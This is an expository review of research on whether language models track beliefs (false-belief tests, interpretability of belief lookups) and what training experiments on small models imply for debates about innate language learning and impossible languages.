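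Other psychologists hold that children develop a rough theory of how minds work, for example that people know what they have seen and act on what they believe. A language model might find the evidence for it in text. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models*, the plot of Little Red Riding Hood depends on the girl not knowing that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place, and fiction is full of such plots. A model that had learned such a theory should be able to apply it to unfamiliar situations.

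Simulation theorists think that people work out what Sally believes by imagining themselves in her place and noticing what they would think. A system with no body or mental life of its own seems to have nothing to simulate with, so this account appears to imply that it would fail. However, van Duijn and colleagues see a parallel to simulation in the way models write as a character, producing what someone in that position would probably say. Some psychologists combine the two accounts, proposing that people use simulation for quick judgments and a theory for slower ones.

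Another account stresses the role of language in learning to track beliefs. Children do better on false-belief tests as they master verbs such as "think" and sentences that contain another sentence, as in "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket". Some studies suggest that learning this language helps cause the improvement. If so, a system that learns only from text should acquire at least part of the ability, and wording should affect its answers. But a child could also learn a theory of mind mainly through conversation, so a model's success would not show which of these two accounts is right about people.

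### Early passes and altered stories

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, recounts the early results. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of his false-belief tasks, and argued that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on a range of tests, including false belief and misdirection. But in 2023 an earlier model had already failed Tomer Ullman's altered false-belief stories, including one in which a bag of popcorn is transparent.

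These results are hard to interpret. The classic stories probably appear in the models' training data, so a model might pass by recalling them. Memorization could also explain the failures, if a model continues the familiar story despite the changes. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that a story that merely looks like a false-belief test can lead a model to attribute a false belief to someone who knows the truth. Researchers have since written new stories and tested whether models can act on others' beliefs as well as describe them.

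### Acting on what others believe

Ackerman had models play a game as player A, with B as a teammate and C and D as opponents. In one round, B puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag, and a correct answer earns the team a point. The model can pass, or it can give up half a point to tell another player something or ask a question. Here the model should tell B about the ball. If B had stayed in the room, the model should pass.

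Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks, while the most recent ones matched ten human volunteers at judging what others knew. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect. Adding events that changed what someone believed made the models less accurate, but adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect when the models acted without written reasoning. This suggests that the successful models were tracking beliefs.

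The remaining weakness was in rounds where the model's own player has to answer after leaving the room while others stayed behind. The player should ask the teammate, because someone may have changed the container's contents. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance in these rounds.

Ackerman then gave some of the more successful models two easier versions, again without written reasoning. In one, a list of what each player knew replaced the story. In the other, the models read the usual story but only had to answer a question about it:

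| What the model has to judge | Correct actions, usual story | Correct actions, with list | Correct answers to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its own player knows | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| Whether a teammate knows | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| A teammate's true or false belief | 64% | 97% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |

The models could nearly always state a teammate's false belief but were much worse at choosing an action that depended on whether a belief was true or false. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this to predicting that an opponent will play rock and then playing scissors. The models did well with the list, so they must have understood the rules.

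Ackerman concludes that models are especially weak at representing their own ignorance. But the story describes the changes a teammate misses and leaves out those the model's own player may have missed, so the model has to consider events that aren't in the text. That might make the task harder regardless of whose ignorance is involved. The human volunteers managed it, though children apparently develop a comparable ability only after the age of five.

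Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used two games in which players benefit from anticipating an opponent. In one, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to the employee's expectations. GPT-5 averaged 0.53 points a round and people 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37, but this rose to 0.56 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing.

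GPT-4.1 may already have had the competence without using it. But DeepSeek and Gemini also scored higher with this instruction, even though DeepSeek predicted the employer's moves no better than chance and Gemini did worse than chance. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 changed its choice in only about 4 per cent of rounds, and DeepSeek in even fewer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models varying their choices more, without better understanding the opponent.

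In the other game, repeated rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 outscored people against every kind of opponent. It also did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. However, people had three seconds per move and had to remember earlier rounds, which the model had in its prompt. The opponents were also programs with a fixed depth of reasoning, so a player could win by working out their rule without attributing beliefs to them.

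### Comparing 41 models with 613 people

If people learn to track beliefs partly from language, the statistics of text should account for some of their answers on false-belief tests. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, using 41 models whose weights anyone can download. Unlike many commercial models, these have published sizes, and researchers know roughly how much text they were trained on.

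In one of the stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back, and the last sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the". The researchers used 12 stories in 16 versions each, or 192 in all. The versions differed in whether David sees Marta move the wine and whether the last sentence uses "thinks" or an action such as "looks for". Each version mentions both places twice, and the place mentioned first and the place mentioned last vary across versions, so a model can't succeed just by choosing the more frequent or more recent one.

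For each version, Trott and colleagues calculated the log odds, log(P(garage) / P(fridge)), from the probabilities a model gave to the two words. If "garage" has a probability of 0.3 and "fridge" 0.1, the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. The log odds are positive when "garage" is more probable and negative when "fridge" is. They called a model sensitive to David's knowledge if its log odds were reliably higher when he missed the move than when he saw it. A sensitive model can still give many wrong answers, because its log odds may be higher when he missed the move but still negative.

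Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive in this sense. The average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and the best models reached 74.5 per cent. The 613 people, who each completed one story, were right 82.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. All seven larger models in a supplementary test were sensitive, but none got more than 73.4 per cent right.

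The researchers then asked whether a model's log odds could fully explain people's answers. If people relied only on the statistics the model had learned, adding whether David saw the move to the model's log odds would not improve predictions of their answers. For every model, it improved them a lot. On their own, the best model's log odds accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in people's answers from one version to another.

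Trott and colleagues don't know what explains the rest, but they suggest experience of the physical world, social interaction and innate constraints. Their result doesn't show that text is insufficient, because larger models did better and the study left out the strongest commercial ones. In Ackerman's game, capable models answered questions about false beliefs almost perfectly, though the stories differed from those Trott and colleagues used, and the models probably had much training beyond predicting text.

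The study gives better evidence that text can produce some of the ability. One of the best models, the base version of OLMo 2 13B, had not been trained to follow instructions, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no sign of the stories in the OLMo training data. This counts against the claim that a learner needs an inborn module to become at all sensitive to what others know, but it doesn't show that children lack one. The experiments with infants bear more directly on that question, because children who expect people to act on false beliefs before they understand sentences with "thinks that" can't have learned this from those sentences.

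### The effect of the word "thinks"

One effect was similar in size in people and models. Both were more likely to choose the garage when the last sentence said what David "thinks" than when it said where he looks, and the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. Trott and colleagues suggest that "David thinks the wine is in the garage" weakly implies that it is somewhere else, since someone who agreed with David would more naturally say that he knows. A learner could pick this up from text, so language statistics could in principle explain this part of people's behaviour. The language account also predicts this kind of effect.

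The word "thinks" can make language models look better at tracking beliefs than they are. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same stories to 17 models and found that using "thinks" raised accuracy when the character had a false belief but lowered it when the belief was true. Larger models also did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. If a model chose the object's original location whenever the last sentence contained "thinks", it would get every false-belief story with that wording right and every true-belief one wrong, so a test of only false beliefs would suggest that it had mastered the task. Real models are less crude, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a direction in the activations that corresponds to "think", and showed by intervening on it that it affects the models' answers. Adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, though the difference is much smaller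 than in models.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested two families of models at different points in their training. Accuracy at tracking beliefs rose above chance only late in training, and only in models that were large enough and trained on enough text. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance at every size. The models could generally report facts about a scene, such as where an object was, before they could report a character's belief about it.

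Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who moves the object, Marta in the example. She always knows where the wine is, so the answer should always be the fridge, but OLMo 2 13B shifted towards the garage when David had missed the move. The model seems to have detected that someone in the story was mistaken without reliably attributing the mistake to the right person. Its high score in the main test therefore overstates how well it tracks who believes what.

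### How a model looks up what a character believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about beliefs, and also examined Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

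The mechanism resembles binding IDs, with tags that record order. For the question about Carla, it works as follows:

1. The model tags Bob, the bottle and beer as the first character, container and drink, and tags Carla, the cup and coffee as the second.
2. It copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the activation for "coffee". These copies are an *address*. The same activation holds the tag "second drink", which is the *payload*.
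3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their tags to the last token, where they act as a *pointer*.
4. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload, "second drink", to the last token.
5. That tag now acts as a pointer itself. The model uses it to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The model processes the story before it receives the question, so it helps to store each fact with an address that a later question can match.

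They tested this account using causal abstraction. In one experiment, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The correct answer about Carla is "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the new one. They copied the last token's activation from the model's run on the new story into its run on the original. If this activation contained the answer, the model should say "tea". If it contained a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories.

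Copying the activation at any layer from 34 to 52 led the model to answer "beer", and copying it after layer 56 led to "tea". The model therefore seems to look up the word between layers 52 and 56. An association between Carla and a particular drink would not easily explain "beer" on its own, because neither story connects her with beer.

The model uses another lookback when the story says that one character can see the other. In stories where Bob can't see Carla, the researchers replaced the activations for the sentence about who sees whom with those from a story where he can. This changed the model's answer about what Bob believes the cup contains from "unknown" to "coffee", but only before about layer 24. After layer 31, replacing the activations for the question and answer had the same effect. Between these layers, they had to replace both sets, as one would expect if a pointer in one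 has to match an address in the other. The payload may be Carla's order tag, though stories with only two characters can't confirm this.

Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results show how the model succeeds, but not how often or what happens when it fails. The basic stories also contain no false beliefs. Carla fills the cup and nobody changes what is in it, so the same lookup could answer a question that isn't about belief, such as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The stories about who can see whom test whether the model distinguishes knowledge from ignorance, which is different from tracking a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a published set of theory of mind stories.

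Wentao Zhu and colleagues studied false beliefs more directly by probing two smaller models. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the probes could separately read out what a character believed and what was true. Shifting activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' scores on theory of mind tests, including tests the probes had not been trained on. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues later found that irrelevant changes in wording disrupted the models' representations of other people's beliefs much more than their representations of the facts.

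### Components shared with pragmatics

People also use theory of mind to understand what a speaker means. A listener can tell that someone who says "Lovely weather" in a storm is probably being ironic, because the speaker can't believe the weather is lovely. Linguists call the study of such meanings pragmatics. Brain imaging suggests that people use some of the same brain regions for pragmatics and theory of mind. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues looked for a similar overlap in language models in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026).

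Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.68. To find out whether models use the same components for both, the researchers used pairs of conditions such as stories about false beliefs and stories about out-of-date timetables. Both involve something that misrepresents the world, but only the first requires thinking about a mind. In 20 models, they set to zero the units whose activity differed most between such conditions, at most 1 per cent of the total. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of units whose activity differed least.

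Switching off the units linked to theory of mind lowered accuracy on tests of both theory of mind and pragmatics, but switching off the comparison units produced most of the same drop. In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy on theory of mind tests fell by 0.25 on the model's scale, only 0.06 more than with the comparison units. Accuracy on pragmatics tests fell by 0.30, only 0.07 more than with the comparison units. General language ability did not clearly decline, but the drop in pragmatics was not reliably larger than the drop in general language.

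Two further results make it doubtful that the shared components are specific to reasoning about minds. The units found with stories about irony and deceit, which should matter most for pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect. Switching off some sets of units also made the models worse at entity tracking, the ability to keep track of objects and their states. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on entity tracking. This would fit the findings about lookbacks, since a model could look up a character's belief the same way it looks up what is in a box.

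### Does a tagged record amount to a belief about a belief?

A spreadsheet that listed where each person last saw each object could pass the Sally-Anne test, but hardly anyone would say it understands what Sally believes. A sceptic can argue that lookbacks only read from a record of this kind. To represent Sally's belief as a belief, a system has to treat the record as her view of the world, which can be wrong and which explains what she does.

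But the simplicity of the lookup doesn't prove the sceptic right. If neuroscientists found that people answer the question by matching a neural tag for Sally to a tag for the basket, nobody would conclude that people don't understand beliefs. Any ability, described in enough detail, consists of steps that don't amount to that ability on their own. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (Van Dijk, 2025) points out that nobody can observe mental states in other people either, and that people attribute them to one another because this helps to predict behaviour. The same reason could justify attributing mental states to a model, if doing so made its behaviour easier to predict.

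Van Dijk also gives a reason to doubt that a belief test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. People know from experience what it is like to handle a conflict between their own belief and someone else's, but a model might produce the right word from the relations between the words in the prompt.

A better way to test whether a record functions as a belief is to check what else depends on it. If someone thinks that Sally wrongly believes the marble is in the basket, that thought affects where they expect her to look, whether they expect her to be surprised and what they think she needs to be told. It doesn't affect what they think Anne believes. People meet this standard well enough in everyday life, although nobody knows which neural records they use. OLMo 2 13B doesn't meet it consistently, since David's mistake affects its answers about Marta. The best models in Ackerman's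 game come much closer when they can write out their reasoning, but his experiments didn't examine how they do it. The lookback experiments did examine a mechanism, but in other models and mostly through answers to direct questions about beliefs.

Van Duijn and colleagues propose an experiment that would combine the two kinds of evidence and that, as far as they know, nobody has done. Researchers would change a model's representation of a belief while the model plays Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to consider what others know without being asked about it.

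A simpler version could use the story about Carla. Researchers would alter the record so that the model answers "beer" when asked what she believes is in the cup. In separate runs, they would ask whether tasting coffee would surprise her, whether she would offer the cup to someone who doesn't drink alcohol, and what is really in the cup. If the record functions as a belief, the model should answer that the coffee would surprise her, that she wouldn't offer the cup, and that the cup still contains coffee. If only the answer about her belief changed, the record would be more like an entry in the spreadsheet.

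## Training experiments and the question of what is innate

A finished language model that passes a false-belief test may have been trained on thousands of similar stories, and outsiders usually can't check. Researchers who train a model from scratch know every sentence it has learned from. They can remove one kind of sentence, or change one part of the network's design, and train it again to see what changes. Nobody could raise a child on deliberately altered English or change what a child is born with.

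*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues that relied on this control. The researchers trained networks on English-like text that included sentences such as "I saw the key to the cabinets", but none in which a phrase like "to the cabinets" came between a subject and its verb. Because the noun just before each verb was always its subject, the text fitted two rules equally well, one in which a verb agrees with its subject and one in which it agrees with the noun just before it. The first rule continues "The key to the cabinets" with "is" and the second with "are", and the networks preferred "is". A finished model would probably prefer "is" too, but it has been trained on countless sentences of this kind, so nobody could tell whether it had learned the rule from simpler ones.

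The text didn't favour either rule, so the preference must have come from the networks. An inductive bias is anything besides the data that leads a learner to prefer one hypothesis over another. Every learner needs one, because many rules fit any set of examples. Children must therefore be born with some biases, and the dispute is about whether any of them are specific to language.

### The poverty of the stimulus

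English speakers turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into a question by moving "can" to the front, which gives "Can the boy who is singing dance?" A child who had heard only short questions, such as "Can the boy dance?", might conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves. That rule would produce "Is the boy who singing can dance?" According to Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, children don't seem to consider this rule seriously. Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus runs roughly as follows:

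1. Children arrive at a particular rule, such as the right one for questions.
2. The speech they hear fits other rules about as well.
3. Something other than this speech must therefore lead them to the right rule.
4. The best explanation is an inborn bias specific to language, such as a preference for rules that depend on the structure of a sentence over rules that depend on the order of its words.

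Critics can accept that children need some bias and still doubt that it is specific to language. They can also doubt that the speech children hear is as uninformative as the argument assumes.

For some patterns, the speech children hear seems to be uninformative. English speakers accept "Who did you say that Sue loves?" but reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?", although both are fine without "that". Ziv and colleagues cite a count by the linguist Colin Phillips, who looked for such questions in 11,308 utterances addressed to children. He found two with "that" in which the question word was not the subject of the embedded clause, and none in which it was.

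A child could hardly learn from the absence of questions about a subject with "that" that they are ungrammatical. Without "that", there were 159 questions about an object and 13 about a subject. At the same ratio, two questions about an object with "that" would correspond to about 0.16 about a subject, so a child would probably hear none even if English allowed them.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

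Large language models learn from far more text than any child hears, so researchers have tried training models on less. In the BabyLM challenge, teams train models on up to 10 million or 100 million words and compare them on tests of grammar and other abilities. Ziv and colleagues tested two BabyLM models and six others, and estimated how long a child would take to hear as many words at 30,000 a day:

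| Model | Training text, in tokens | Time a child would need |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks trained on speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| Smaller BabyLM model | 10 million | 1 year |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
| Larger BabyLM model | 100 million | 9 years |
| BERT | 3.5 billion | 320 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | 821,250 years |

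One test used questions with "that". Two others used sentences in which a question phrase fills two gaps, such as "I know which boys we believe that Bob will see eventually and that Jennifer will hug soon". After "hug", the next word should be "soon" rather than "you", because "which boys" is already the object of "hug". A model passed if it gave the grammatical word the higher probability. On all three tests, every model except Llama preferred the ungrammatical word in the vast majority of cases.

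Ziv and colleagues call this criterion extremely lenient, because even a tiny preference for the right word counts as a pass. But the test is also harsh in another way, because "you" is much more common than "soon" and "hug" usually has an object after it. A model might have learned that "which boys" makes another object less likely and still rate "you" as more probable. Futrell and Mahowald show that raw probabilities can mislead in this way, since GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a higher probability than "The ancient crustaceans expired", which has rarer words. A fairer test would measure how much adding "which boys" raises the probability of "soon" relative to "you". The results show that the smaller models hadn't mastered these patterns, though they may still have learned something about them.

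Other evidence also suggests that quantity matters. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on speech to children, and at least some of the networks failed to learn the right rule for yes-or-no questions. By contrast, Suzuki and Sugawara cite a 2025 study in which models trained to follow instructions generally judged such questions correctly, along with some of the sentences with two gaps.

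Researchers disagree about what would close the gap between models and children. If children succeed because they are born with grammatical structure, building such structure into networks should help. Futrell and Mahowald report that networks designed to build syntax trees learn somewhat more efficiently but remain far behind children. In a commentary on their article, the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, who believe in inborn biases, say much the same about Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths's attempt to give a network something like a universal grammar. These failures don't refute nativism, since the researchers may have built in the wrong structure, but nativists can't yet identify a structure that closes the gap.

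Another possibility is that children learn from richer experience. In his commentary, Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind describes simulated agents that learned to follow instructions in a three-dimensional world. They handled new combinations of words much better than agents that learned the same tasks from flat pictures. He also warns against comparing word counts too literally. In one standard collection of training text, a single 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times, so 3.5 million tokens of the collection provide only 61 words of experience.

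Children also use language to get things done. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues describe a study that compared how a model and Finnish and Polish children learned verb endings. The second person ("you") was very frequent in the speech the children heard, and the model mastered it before the first person, but the children mastered the first person earlier, presumably because they talk about themselves. In recent BabyLM work, some researchers have rewarded models for communicating successfully, but Bunzeck and colleagues report that this has mostly lowered the models' scores on language tests.

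### Whether learners must have strict limits

For decades, linguists and engineers assumed that a learner that could entertain almost any hypothesis would simply memorise its examples, and that a successful learner therefore needed a restricted set of hypotheses. Generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, used such restrictions to explain both how children learn from limited speech and why the world's languages have so much in common.

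Futrell and Mahowald argue that deep learning has undermined this assumption. As a network grows, it first makes fewer errors on new examples, then more as it gains the capacity to memorise its training examples, and then fewer again, a pattern known as double descent. The largest networks could memorise everything but still generalise well, apparently because training steers them towards simple solutions. Futrell and Mahowald call this a soft bias, one that makes some hypotheses harder to reach without ruling them out. They conclude that children may still have strict inborn limits, but that linguists can no longer argue that any successful learner must have them.

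Training experiments also suggest that people and models share some soft biases that are not about grammar as such. One is a preference for patterns in which words that predict each other stand close together. Another is a preference for rules whose result doesn't flip with every small change. For example, no known language requires words to contain an odd number of "s" sounds, a rule under which adding or removing one "s" would always change whether a word is well formed. Transformers can represent such a rule but rarely learn one.

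Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski reply in their commentary that these soft biases depend on hard assumptions built into the network, including a fixed set of hypotheses it can represent. They argue that supposedly general biases are really specific biases of a different sort. They are right that every network starts with some structure. But a preference for nearby patterns could also help a network learn music or computer code, so it is not what nativists usually mean by an inborn grammar.

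The linguists Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt make what seems to me the strongest objection,

 which concerns a restriction on moving words out of certain phrases. English speakers reject "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" They also reject "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need" and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need". The sentences look different but break the same restriction, which also appears in unrelated languages. Howitt and colleagues gave a language model further training on grammatical sentences of the "It is syntax that" kind. The model learned the restriction for these sentences but lost it for the "easy" kind, as if the two had nothing to do with each other.

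This training experiment also suggests that the model lacked a generalisation that people have. Other researchers have found that models process some of these constructions with shared components. Lidz and Howitt answer that those constructions look alike on the surface, so the overlap may not reflect an abstract rule.

Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues add that most of the favourable evidence comes from English. They tested language models on a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic that children seem to master after hearing at most 20 million words. Native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the correct sentences and 0.3 per cent of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance, although they had probably trained on far more Icelandic than a child hears.

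Researchers on either side of the debate about innateness can use neural networks. Heinz and Rawski point out that generative linguists have worked with ideas from neural networks for 30 years, and McCoy and Griffiths's experiment shows that a researcher can try to put a nativist theory into a network and test it. Futrell and Mahowald accept in their reply that language models may have learned the structures that generative linguists describe. If so, the linguists would be right about the structures, even if they were wrong that every learner must start with them.

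### Impossible languages

In 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". If that were true, the models could not explain why human languages have the form they do. Pinker and Prince had made the same argument about the past-tense network that could learn to reverse words.

In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested the claim by training copies of GPT-2 from scratch on ordinary English and on altered versions of the same text. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length. Others reversed all or part of each sentence, or put an agreement marker exactly four tokens away from the verb, a rule that requires counting.

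They compared the copies' perplexity on new text during training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell fastest for ordinary English, which Futrell and Mahowald take as evidence that the model's biases partly match the structure of human language.

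Bowers and Mitchell object that the two hardest languages were poor choices. Randomly shuffled text has no word order to learn, so it isn't a language. Text with a different fixed order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once, which any learner should find harder than one. The model learned several of the other altered languages almost as easily as English. The linguist Tim Hunter also objects that the experiment never compared an impossible language with one whose rules depend on phrases. A marker four tokens from the verb may be hard to learn because it is far away, rather than because its position depends on counting. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare a counting rule with a phrase-based rule that places the marker just as far away.

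Ziv and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller transformer and more languages. They took 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew, and compared each altered language with a suitable original:

| Change | Was the altered version harder than the original? |
|---|---|
| Reversing each sentence from a random point onwards | Yes, in English, Italian and Russian |
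| Reversing whole sentences | Not in Italian, where the original was harder |
| Swapping the first and third tokens | No, the original was harder in all four languages |
| Putting a marker three tokens after each verb instead of directly after it | Yes, in English, Italian and Russian |

They also compared perplexity across languages, and found that English with the marker right after the verb was harder to predict than Italian or Russian with the marker three tokens later. This is weaker evidence because the texts differed in content and the researchers replaced all but the 50,000 most common words in each language with a single "unknown" token. A language with many rare word forms will contain more of these tokens, which could make its text easier to predict.

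The comparisons within a language are fairer, and the result with swapped tokens is the clearest problem for Futrell and Mahowald. No known language forms sentences this way, yet the altered text was easier for the model every time. Reversing whole sentences is less of a problem, because it keeps the words of each phrase together, and Ziv and colleagues note that such a language isn't considered humanly impossible. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* also concludes that language models fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. Together, the experiments refute the claim that models learn all languages equally easily, but the models' difficulties only partly match the limits of human language.

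Researchers also know surprisingly little about those limits. Futrell and Mahowald discuss one of the most relevant studies, from 1993, which had only five participants. A man with an exceptional gift for languages and four linguistics students tried to learn an artificial language with supposedly impossible rules. The man seems to have learned the impossible word order and agreement, but not a rule that required counting words.

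Even if a model had difficulty learning exactly the languages that don't exist, this might not explain why they don't exist. Jennifer Culbertson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith describe experiments in which volunteers learn a miniature language and pass it on to others. If the volunteers only have to learn the language, it becomes easy to learn but useless for communication. It develops a structure like that of real languages only when they also have to communicate with it. Kallini and Christopher Potts therefore propose using models as tools for testing specific ideas. For example, researchers could limit a model's memory of earlier words and see whether it then separates possible from impossible languages more sharply.

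### How varied data leads to symbolic rules

These studies test whether a network learns a pattern, but not how it does so. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch to find out when they develop symbolic mechanisms like the symbol abstraction heads in Llama3-70B. They used the same kind of ABA and ABB problems as Yang and colleagues, but with only one complete example. In an ABA problem, the answer after "cup sky cup, tree nail" is "tree", and in an ABB problem, the answer after "cup sky sky, tree nail" is "nail". They normally drew new tokens at random for each problem.

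They tested for a symbolic representation of the rule at the third word, where the two patterns diverge:

1. They averaged the network's activations at this word over 1,000 ABA problems, and again over 1,000 ABB problems made from the same words. The difference between the averages should then reflect the rule, not the words.
2. In a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average from the activation and added the ABB average, at every layer.
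3. They checked whether the network now gave the ABB answer, such as "nail" instead of "tree". The share of problems in which the answer switched is the flip rate.

The flip rate was near 0 per cent for networks trained on 200 examples and 100 per cent for those trained on 100,000 or more. But the networks trained on few examples also failed on new problems, so they had no general method that the intervention could reveal.

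A second experiment is more informative because all the networks did well on ordinary new problems. Li and Webb varied how well a word's identity predicted its role. In the extreme case, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then identify "cup" as an A word and repeat the A word from the incomplete example, without comparing any words. The flip rate fell from 98 per cent, when any word could fill either role, to near 0 per cent in this case. The networks had found a shortcut that their accuracy on ordinary problems did not reveal.

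The variety of words and rules also mattered. With two rules, the flip rate was 5 per cent for a vocabulary of 100 words and close to 100 per cent for 500 or more. When Li and Webb kept the vocabulary at 100 words but used ten rules, the flip rate rose to 95 per cent. However, the ten rules were five-word patterns, such as ABCBA, while the two rules were three-word patterns, so the longer patterns may account for some of the increase.

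Li and Webb measured these rates when a network first got 95 per cent of problems right. Networks with small vocabularies later developed the symbolic method if training continued long enough. Network size also made a difference. With a 50-word vocabulary, a two-layer network had a flip rate of 96 per cent at this accuracy, while the standard 12-layer network was still at 0. They suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

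Other features of the design mattered surprisingly little. Li and Webb took three features of the transformer that might help it process symbols and changed them one at a time. The flip rate stayed at 90 per cent or more. They then trained a multilayer perceptron, a much simpler network with no attention. It reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as much training as the transformer to solve the task.

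They found a similar pattern in a binding task, in which a network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and should answer "tall". Both the transformer and the simpler network developed something like binding IDs, and swapping these made them give the other person's attribute every time. The swap had this effect 44 per cent of the time when each word served only as a name or only as an attribute during training, and 23 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of five words.

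Li and Webb acknowledge several limits. Their transformers reproduced only the first of Llama's three kinds of attention head. The networks were small and were trained on only one kind of task, so large models trained on ordinary text might develop differently. Nobody yet knows how the network without attention carries out its method. A program that followed the rules perfectly generated the training problems, so the symbolic structure was already in the data, as it was in Lake and Baroni's meta-learning experiment.

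The results are still evidence about what a learner must have from the start. Nobody built variables into these networks, yet even a very simple design learned something that works like a variable. But the networks needed at least thousands of examples, whereas the seven-month-old infants in Marcus's experiments learned such patterns after a few minutes of listening. The infants may have been born with a tendency to notice repetition, or they may have learned it from seven months of seeing and hearing the world.

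### What remains of nativism

The training experiments are strong evidence against the claim that a learner can acquire grammatical or symbolic structure only if it is built in. In his commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, the child language researcher Ben Ambridge calls language models an existence proof that a learner can acquire a productive grammar from individual utterances alone, though he also writes that he would uninvent the models if he could.

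Nativists can give up this claim and still hold that children need inborn knowledge of language to learn from the speech they actually hear. The evidence on this second claim is much less one-sided. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears have failed on some of the patterns nativists care about most, as nativists would predict. But these models had only text, so people who think children benefit from seeing, acting and conversing would predict the same failures.

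Ziv and colleagues point out that critics of nativism often treat language models as proxies for some other theory that has less built-in grammar than Chomsky's, without claiming that the models themselves are good theories of people. If a proxy learns a pattern from realistic data, the theory it stands for may be able to explain how children learn it. But critics have rarely said what that theory is, so it is hard to tell whether the models are good proxies for it. This also weakens the case against the critics, because GPT-2 may fail due to some feature that the unstated theory doesn't share.

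Futrell and Mahowald similarly ask nativists for a system with an inborn grammar that learns a language as well as neural networks do, which nativists have not produced. Lidz and Howitt reply that explicit models of acquisition explain the order in which children learn, while language models don't. Infants understand how a verb relates to its neighbouring subject and object at about 15 months, a few months before they can connect a question word to a distant verb. The models they cite show why the first kind of knowledge is needed for the second, but these models cover only small parts of a language.

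Questions like "Who did you say that loves Sue?" would be a good test of the two positions, because children hear so little that could teach them the pattern. If a network without built-in grammar learned it from ten million words of ordinary speech to children, along with the accompanying sights and sounds, the poverty of the stimulus argument would fail for this pattern, though children might still learn it another way. If such networks kept failing until researchers added one specific grammatical bias, nativists would have the evidence they currently lack.

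## From human-like output to human-like reasoning and values

When a shopper adds 36 and 59 on paper and gets 95, we can infer that she almost certainly added the units, carried the one and added the tens, because nearly everyone learns that method at school. A language model's answer of 95 is not the same kind of evidence that it used this method, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For the same reason, a match between models and people does not prove that models reason like people or that people work like models.

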